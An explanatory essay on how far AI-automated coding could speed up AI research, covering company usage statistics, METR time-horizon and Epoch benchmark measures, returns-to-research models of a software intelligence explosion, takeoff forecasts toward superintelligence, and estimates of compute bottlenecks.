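# What happens after coding is automated: the pace of AI research and its wider effects

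## What automated coding is and how it could speed up AI research

Developing an AI model largely consists of writing software. Engineers write programs that collect and clean the training data, train the model on thousands of chips, and test the result. Since 2025, AI systems have taken over a growing share of this work at the companies that make them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of the code these systems write is used to build the next generation of models.

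Automated coding means that AI systems do the software work of AI development with little human help. Automated AI research is broader, with AI systems doing all of the research and development, including choosing what to study and judging the results. Researchers, economists and AI companies disagree about whether automated coding would lead to automated AI research, how quickly, and how everyone else would be affected.

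They also mean different things by "automated". An essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, points out that AI research is unlikely to be automated in one recognisable event. The same holds for coding. In the weakest sense, AI writes most of the lines, while people decide what the code should do and check it. In a stronger sense, AI completes whole projects. A person states a goal, and the system finds a method, then writes, tests and repairs the code. In the strongest sense, human engineers add no value, so a company would lose nothing by leaving the AI systems to work without them.

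### How much of the coding AI does

AI already writes most of the lines. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that it merged into its codebase as of May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool with which the model edits and runs code itself. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines and not their worth. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes*, argues that under standard economic assumptions it still implies that coding agents more than double what an individual researcher gets done. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.)

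Results on whole projects are more mixed. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's services by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. In another case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster with very little explanation, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to a single debugging setting, which would have taken a person two or three days. In both cases success was easy to recognise because the errors stopped. According to Anthropic, Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another Claude model did the grading.

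OpenAI's numbers are lower. In September 2026 the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A November follow-up with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), counted only the tasks that agents finished alone. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI cautioned that some of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026).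 Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users.

AI-written code may pass automatic tests and still not be good enough for a project to accept. METR (2026) examined this in March using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix real bugs reported in open-source projects and automatic tests score the fixes. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. METR estimated that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. This estimate adjusts for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects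 had actually adopted. Some of the rejected AI fixes were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem.

The five models in the study were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, all more than a year old by December 2026. Each had one attempt and no feedback, and METR does not present the result as a limit on what models can do. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. The figure of one half is therefore probably out of date. The gap between passing a test and satisfying the code's maintainer has probably lasted longer, in some form.

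No company has reached the point where human engineers add no value. Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which could not happen if the reviews were worthless. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. One internal OpenAI poll comes close to suggesting otherwise. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. But the researchers were comparing assistants for themselves, so the poll doesn't show whether the model could do the work without them.

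### Two measures of capability

Much of the argument about the future rests on extending trend lines, and two measures supply most of the lines. One is METR's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In simplified form,

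P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time that a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

An eight-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take skilled people, not how long the system works unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't mean that the system can replace a day of an employee's work, because the people who were timed were new to the problem, as a newly hired contractor would be, and the tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check.

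Horizons have grown very fast. By Anthropic's account, Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of twelve hours. METR then ran short of tasks hard enough to measure newer models. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. If a model passes nearly every task, the estimated task length at which it succeeds half the time depends on a few tasks and some guesswork about how long they take.

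METR replaced the suite on 20 November 2026 and published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models did worse where success was hard to check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that would take a person about one working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

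How much of this carries over to real work is disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark horizons with the companies' own records of delegated tasks. At 80% success, he finds horizons of about nine minutes inside Google and, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible requests, sixteen minutes inside OpenAI. The benchmark trend would suggest horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because task length is measured by how long a person takes. An expert who knows the codebase may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's newcomers, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company. Naam also extrapolated his benchmark figures from another index rather than measuring them directly. Even so, his comparison is a good reason not to treat a one-week horizon as equivalent to a week of a colleague's work.

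The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. A single benchmark becomes less useful as models approach its maximum score, as happened with SWE-bench, where scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues, sets out the method. Every model has a capability C, every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is an S-shaped function of α(C − D). Fitting all the known scores at once gives the values of C, so two models that never took the same test can be compared as long as other models link their tests. The zero point and the size of a unit are conventions, so only differences between values are meaningful. By Naam's rule of thumb, five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time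 horizon. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which METR has used to study whether the company's progress has sped up, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes. The ECI does not measure skills that no benchmark tests.

### The steps and inputs of AI research

Consider an invented but ordinary project. A team suspects that a model would learn mathematics better if it met easy problems before hard ones.

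| Step | What the team does | Is it coding? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Picks this idea over many others that compete for the same chips | No |
| Design | Chooses the model size, a comparison run with the problems in random order, and the result that would count as success | Mostly not |
| Code | Writes the program that sorts the problems, changes the training program, builds the test | Yes |
| Run | Launches the training runs, watches for crashes, restarts them | Partly; much of it is waiting for the chips |
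| Interpretation | Works out whether a two-point gain is real, is chance, or comes from test problems that leaked into the training data | The checks are, the verdict is not |
| Next choice | Drops the idea, repeats it at a larger scale, or puts it into the main training run | No |

AI companies divide their staff along similar lines. According to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, research scientists handle hypotheses, experimental design and the allocation of computing power, while research engineers write, run and debug code. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work more finely. It lists more than sixty tasks in six groups (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. OpenAI sorted its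 agents' output by this scheme and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it through August 2026.

The middle steps matter for speed because they take up much of the time. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI described hypotheses as quick to produce and implementation as slow, with both essential. Suppose coding takes 60% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 40 + 6 = 46% of its former time, so it runs about 2.2 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would run only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40% remains. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. It applies to one project at a time, however. A researcher whose agents write the code can run several projects at once, so total output can rise by more than the speed of any one project, until some other resource runs short.

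Besides researchers' labour, AI development uses experiment compute (computing power for testing ideas), training compute (computing power for the final, very large training run) and data, any of which might run short. Automated coding adds directly to the labour. It can also get more work out of existing chips, though it doesn't add new ones. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic cautions against reading these multiples as speed-ups of real training, where the starting code leaves less room for improvement.

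Automated coding can also help produce training data. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, an employee of a leading company said he had used AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company's stock of chips had also grown, so it is unclear how much AI agents contributed.

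### The feedback idea

The idea that machines might improve machines long predates these systems. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, framed this as a question about rates of return. He asked whether each round of improvement leads to a larger or a smaller one when a system uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. Good's argument shows that such a loop can exist, but whether it speeds up or dies away depends on those returns.

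The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. The "self" can mislead, since no program needs to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the loop can run through a whole organisation of AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers. Whitfill and Cunningham found that some writers use the term whenever AI helps to improve AI, others only when the feedback makes growth faster than exponential, and others only when no human takes part. OpenAI uses the broadest sense, defining it as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. In December 2026, recursive self-improvement is under way by OpenAI's definition but has not begun by Anthropic's, so headlines that seem to contradict each other may describe the same facts.

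*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a test that depends less on who does the work. To pass, a system must help produce a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less effort, or a larger one with the same resources, and such gains must continue from one successor to the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps getting faster without growth in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs.

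There are three broad views of what will happen after coding is automated. The first is that AI will take over the rest of AI research as it took over coding, and progress will keep accelerating as each model helps build the next one faster. The second is that AI will speed up research, but the acceleration will fade because computing power is scarce, experiments are slow and some decisions still need human judgement. The third is that even very fast progress inside AI companies will change the wider world slowly, because skill at improving AI may not carry over to most other work and because firms, laws and physical industry take time to adapt.

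## The view that AI research will accelerate itself

AI research differs from most research in that its product can help do the research. A new AI model can start work on its successor as soon as its training ends, using chips that the company already owns, whereas a new drug does not help chemists find the next one. People who expect AI progress to accelerate argue that once AI does all of the research, every improvement will make the workforce looking for the next one larger or more able.

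Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They assume that AI research has just been automated and that the stock of chips never grows again, then ask whether progress would speed up or slow down. They call the first outcome a "software intelligence explosion", in which better software alone produces rapid and accelerating progress. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including model design, training methods, training data and the tools built around a finished model.

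They hold the hardware fixed because sceptics usually cite it as the limit on progress. Better chips take a long time to design and manufacture, whereas better software can run on existing chips at once. Companies would keep buying chips, so the assumption makes the case harder to prove. It also fixes the computing power available for experiments, which critics consider the main obstacle.

### A workforce of copies

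Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so when training ends, the company can use the same chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that in early 2025 the chips needed to train such a model could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once, each producing about ten words a second, and they expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. By comparison, perhaps a few hundred thousand people worldwide do research on AI software, and most of them don't work on the most capable models.

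A copy may do much less work than a human researcher, though. The first systems able to do the whole job might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson answer that the systems would need less computation as software improved. They also expect AI to be much better than people at most research tasks by the time it can barely do the hardest ones.

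As AI takes over some research tasks, people can concentrate on the ones it still does badly. If AI handles 95% of the tasks and the researchers all move to the other 5%, those tasks get twenty times as much human effort as before. On this view, research speeds up well before AI takes over the last task, and automated coding is an early part of that process.

Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of language-model software was doubling about every six months, and they guess that a far larger workforce would cut the doubling time to a month or two. The six-month estimate is roughly midway between two figures. Training efficiency had doubled about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to fourteen. The amount of text that a dollar buys from a model of given quality had doubled every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins explain part of that increase.

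### Whether each doubling comes sooner

An initial jump in speed might not lead to an explosion. The easiest improvements come first, so later ones take more work, and progress could slow down again. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, who together write two papers a month, and the cycle repeats. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the number of papers needed for each doubling rises.

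| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, tripling each time | Months taken | Papers needed, rising by half each time | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce, so doublings speed up if the number of papers needed for each one grows by less than a factor of two, and slow down if it grows by more. If the number triples each time, each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before, and progress fades. If it rises by half, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes two months, all the doublings together take no more than eight months, however many there are. Infinite progress in eight months is impossible, so the returns must worsen at some point.

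Outside the toy example, Eth and Davidson use a single number, the returns to research (r), which is how many times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If S is the level of software and E is total effort so far, then S is proportional to E^r. When AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, the effort added each month is proportional to S, because better software means more or better AI researchers. Total effort therefore grows at a rate proportional to E^r, and the time it takes to double is proportional to E^(1−r). Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

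For r = 1.2 that factor is about 0.87, and for r = 0.8 it is about 1.15. If the first doubling of effort takes a month in both cases, then with r = 1.2, ten doublings take just under six months, the tenth takes about nine days, and software ends up about 4,000 times better. With r = 0.8, ten doublings take twenty months, the tenth takes three and a half months, and software ends up 256 times better. Most published estimates of r are too imprecise to distinguish 0.8 from 1.2.

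Progress could still be fast for a while if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and software doubles in the first month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software improves about 30-fold in the first year. They estimate that recent progress from software and hardware together is roughly 64-fold a year, and they treat the two figures as comparable because both are rough. So even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, progress could continue at something like the recent pace for about a year after AI systems can do all of AI research.

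A common objection is that ideas get harder to find. Across the economy, research effort has for decades grown faster than income per person, so each further gain has taken more research. Eth and Davidson agree, but r already includes this effect, so the dispute is about the value of r. Each doubling of software takes about 1.8 times as much research as the previous one if r = 1.2, and about 2.4 times as much if r = 0.8. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the difficulty grows faster than the workforce only when r = 0.8.

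The objection is stronger against the assumption that r stays the same as software improves. Eth and Davidson's evidence for that assumption is mostly indirect. For example, over several decades, the costs of transistors and solar panels fell by a steady percentage with each doubling of total production. They concede that a different relationship could overturn their analysis.

### Estimates of r

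Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth rates of total research effort and software efficiency. If total effort doubles every twelve months and efficiency doubles every eight, r is 1.5. Eth and Davidson take their figures mainly from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

Epoch AI's central estimate of r for image recognition is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. It also has estimates for computer chess (0.8), linear programming, a method of optimising under constraints (1.1), the amount of training data that systems need to learn by trial and error (1.6), and programs that solve logical satisfiability problems (3.5). Of these fields, Eth and Davidson give image recognition the most weight. Preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested that r for language models is at least as high as for image recognition.

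Four of the five central estimates are above 1, which supports the view. But a count of researchers is a crude measure of research effort, since the average researcher may have become more or less skilled as the field grew. The image-recognition figure also measures the computing power needed to train a model, while the feedback loop depends on how much research a fixed set of chips can do. And researchers' computing power was growing quickly throughout the period, so it may account for some of the progress credited to their labour.

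Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is between 1 and 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. The threshold of 1 is twice the bottom of that lower range and half the top. They conclude that an explosion is reasonably likely but that nobody can be confident either way, and the data don't support a much stronger conclusion.

### How fast and how far

Davidson continued the work with Tom Houlden in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model's three main parameters are the initial speed-up from automated AI research, the returns to research, and the distance to the limits of software.

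To estimate the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden suppose that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that each think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. Scarce computing power keeps the gain in speed far below 900-fold. They draw on a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers imply software progress about 10 times as fast when they were asked directly about the total effect, and 28 times as fast when they were asked about each source of speed-up separately. A simple economic formula gives 15 times. Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The median is lower than all three estimates partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

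For the returns to research, they start from the image-recognition figure and adjust it five times.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better capabilities | More efficient training also produces more able models, which are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Improvements after training | Fine-tuning, prompting and added tools bring further gains | 4 |
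| No growth in experiment compute | Extra labour achieves less without extra experiments | 3 |
| Fixed scale of hardware | Each larger scale used to open up new, easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Easy gains already made | Software will be closer to its limits by the time AI does all the research | 1.2 |

The first adjustment matters most because it doubles the estimate. Davidson and Houlden base it on small machine-learning experiments, which give a multiplier of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which give 2.5. They also calculate r from efficiency alone, leaving out better capabilities, and get a value between 1 and 2, but this calculation omits the two hardware reductions in the table. If those also apply, the range falls to roughly 0.4 to 0.8, below the threshold. The case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on how much more research can be done with a more capable model than with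 more copies of a current one, and there is little direct evidence on that.

The third parameter is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. A person's lifetime of learning takes an estimated 10^24 computing operations. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first AI able to do all of AI research will take about 10^28, so efficiency could improve about 10,000-fold before it matched human learning. They also list ways to do better than the brain, such as using far more data, choosing it better, and exchanging information directly between copies. Altogether they allow for 6 to 16 further tenfold improvements, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. Even the low end is far beyond the largest gain Epoch AI has documented, which is about two tenfold improvements over three years.

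The simulation calculates the time for each doubling of software in turn. Each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, and r falls steadily until it reaches zero at the limit. The extra term p, with a median of 0.3, measures how much additional labour helps. At that value, twice as many AI researchers raise the pace of progress by only about 23%, because they duplicate one another's work and share the same chips. Progress therefore accelerates much less than in the simple example. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, compared with 89% if labour were all that mattered.

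Davidson and Houlden ran the calculation many times, drawing each parameter at random from its range. They found about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that ten years would. They found about a 40% chance of three years of progress within four months. A year of progress here means the combined progress from hardware and software in a year at recent rates. GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, came out three years before the first version of ChatGPT.

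Most of this does not require a self-reinforcing loop. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so a year of software improving eight times as fast, with no further acceleration, would deliver four years of total progress. In their median case, r falls below 1 about a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress then begins to slow. Ten years of progress in one year is less likely because it requires both lasting favourable returns and distant limits.

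Training time makes little difference to Davidson and Houlden's results. New software has to go into a new model before it can improve the AI workforce, and large training runs take months. But a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs instead of making the next model more capable. When Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off, their probabilities moved by only a percentage point or two. The inputs are a much larger source of uncertainty. They describe their own model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

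### From automated coding to superintelligence

All of this begins once AI can do the whole of AI research. Getting from automated coding to that point takes a further argument, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has developed in the most detail. The first version is *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), written for *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. It sets out four milestones along the path and estimates how long people would need to cross each gap without AI help or extra training compute. It then estimates how much AI at each milestone would speed up the work.

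| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up of software research | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the company's best engineer, faster and in many copies | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the work of the best researcher, faster and in many copies | 25 times | 19 years |
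| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research at a level far above the best person | 250 times | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task at a level far above the best person | 2,000 times | – |

Amdahl's law keeps the first speed-up small, because coding is only part of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding becomes about 100 times faster but research as a whole becomes only about five times faster.

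Even so, a fivefold speed-up would cut four years of human research to less than ten months, and the speed-up grows as AI approaches the next milestone. The simulation's median time to reach that milestone is about four months. Four forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a more cautious combined estimate of between six and seven months.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated what a superhuman coder would still lack as a researcher. They gave a 15% chance that it would already be a superhuman researcher, since nobody can reliably guess which skills will prove hard. They gave a 55% chance that it would lack only the right training. Someone would then have to build practice environments that teach research skills, which is largely software work that an automated coder can do. They gave the remaining 30% to a deeper problem that needs new science, such as learning from less data or learning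 where answers are hard to score. Fast coding would then help less directly, by making experiments quicker to set up.

The median estimates for the three gaps add up to 118 years of human research, which the forecast fits into about one year. The estimates for the later gaps are barely more than guesses, and the 80% interval for the last one runs from 2.4 years to a million. Davidson and Houlden consider the forecast aggressive, and their own model gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the forecast's median.

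At the end of 2025, AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which makes the next step depend on one skill. The model's first milestone is the automated coder. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work, which is close to the strongest sense of automated coding. The update moved Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

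After that milestone, the important skill is what AI Futures Project calls research taste, the judgement needed to choose good directions, select experiments and learn from the results. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but its chips limit how many it can run, so further improvements in coding matter less and less. Better judgement gets more progress out of each experiment. The group expects the time between an automated coder and a superhuman researcher to depend on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's judgement is by then, and how quickly that judgement improves.

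The last stage depends on the same skill, because better judgement produces better software, which produces AI with better judgement. The group asks whether this loop could accelerate without more chips or better coding, which it calls a "taste-only singularity". In its median case the loop doesn't accelerate, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of its simulations, and 17% of simulations are at least as aggressive as *AI 2027*.

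In Eth and Davidson's formula, a slowdown of 20% per doubling corresponds to an r of about 0.8, compared with equivalent values of 1.6 to 2.8 in *AI 2027*. The comparison is loose because the two groups measure software in different units, but it shows that some of the best-known proponents of rapid acceleration have lowered their estimate substantially. They did so mainly because they now estimate that AI's judgement improves more slowly, based on how quickly AI had moved through the range of human performance on other measures.

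The group still considers a fast transition to superintelligence quite possible, because in the new model companies keep adding chips. That acceleration would not be self-sustaining, since it would come partly from the added chips and not only from AI improving AI research. Eli Lifland expects a somewhat faster transition than the model predicts. AI might also speed up chip design and production, and companies with abundant AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

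AI Futures Project revised the model again in 2026. It added the time needed to train each new AI system, which made the fastest transitions less likely, although the same addition had hardly affected Davidson and Houlden's results. A second change had the opposite effect. After seeing work on a new test of research judgement, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast that skill improves as effective compute (training compute adjusted for better software) grows, from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. Kokotajlo's estimate was already 3. This parameter accounts for more of their disagreement about what follows automated coding than any other.

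The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* depends on treating judgement as a skill separate from software engineering. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) combines the two, so it covers only the period leading up to full automation. A reader commenting on the *AI Futures Model* accepted the distinction but questioned how judgement could grow so fast. The reader argued that judgement is a feel for which experiments will be informative, and that researchers acquire it by running experiments or learning from those who did. The reader added that it goes out of date as models grow and old lessons stop applying.

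One of the model's authors replied that this refinement probably wouldn't change the results much, but gave no calculation. Whether it would depends on how much AI can learn from each experiment. If it learns little, its judgement can improve only as fast as the available chips can run new experiments, and adding more AI researchers will not help much.

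## The view that the acceleration will run into limits

Automated coding speeds up only one part of AI research, so Amdahl's law limits the overall gain in speed. If coding takes 40% of a project's time and AI cuts that to nothing, the project runs only 1.67 times as fast. For the project to run ten times as fast, AI would have to automate 90% of the work. According to Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the speed-up in any field depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks.

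The calculation assumes that the team keeps choosing the same projects, but automating coding gives it a reason to change. Suppose project A needs four weeks of coding and six weeks of other work, project B needs sixteen weeks of coding and four of other work, and the two are equally valuable. Before automation, A takes ten weeks and B takes twenty, so the team does A. Once coding takes no time, A takes six weeks and B takes four, so the team switches to B and gets results 2.5 times as fast. Timing only projects like A would give a speed-up of 1.67, and timing only projects like B would give 5.

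Many of the projects that automated coding makes worthwhile still use a lot of computing power. An agent might write forty variants of a training method in an afternoon, but testing them all takes forty times as much chip time as testing one.

### Whether labour can replace computing power

Experiments already use most of the computing power that goes into developing models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models, are similar. Sceptics conclude that a vastly larger AI workforce would mostly wait for chips. The large share used for experiments doesn't prove this alone, because a company with plenty of chips and few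 researchers may run experiments that careful thought could have replaced.

Economists describe how well one input replaces another with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and α is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), is the percentage by which a firm minimising its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a fixed stock of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the fixed stock caps the pace of progress. The table shows the pace of progress, as a multiple of the starting pace, when labour grows, compute stays fixed, and the two inputs have equal weight.

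| ρ (and σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (2), substitutes | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | None |
| 0 (1), the dividing line | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| −0.2 (0.83), weak complements | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.4 (0.71), complements | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −1 (0.5), strong complements | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 2.4 with ten times the labour, and by a factor of more than a thousand with 10,000 times the labour. Progress starts to slow once it nears its ceiling, because ideas keep getting harder to find and extra labour no longer compensates.

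Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) examines the argument that limited computing power will cap the acceleration. The cap depends on how easily research labour can substitute for compute, which economists describe with a parameter that is more negative when substitution is harder. Their estimates for labour and capital run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI had used an estimate of −0.4, from a study of US manufacturing, to argue that an explosion could end early. If these estimates applied to AI research, its top speed would be somewhere between 2 and 100 times today's pace, however many AI researchers a company had and however able they were.

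Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI companies themselves and worked out what each value would imply. If σ is below 1, software progress can explode only if it would have done so with a constant number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, that the returns to research (r) exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of the research inputs must exceed 1, so if that share is one third, r must exceed 3. Of the five fields with estimates of r, only research on logical satisfiability problems, at 3.5, is that high.

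The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations in total. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If compute and labour were complements, the companies should have spent a growing share of their budgets on labour, because they would have needed more people to use the extra compute. Instead, labour's share shrank. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which indicates that the two inputs are strong substitutes.

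Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis on the assumption that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, rather than computing power as such. Those models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies still spent a growing share on compute. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments also increases.

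The data are too weak to show which of the two versions is correct. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute at every company, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The assumption also fixes the number of large experiments each company could run, which is one of the two inputs whose effect the second version tries to measure. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. The version based on raw computing power rests on somewhat better data. But if it were correct, adding the size of the largest training runs to the analysis should not have changed the answer, and it changed the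 answer completely.

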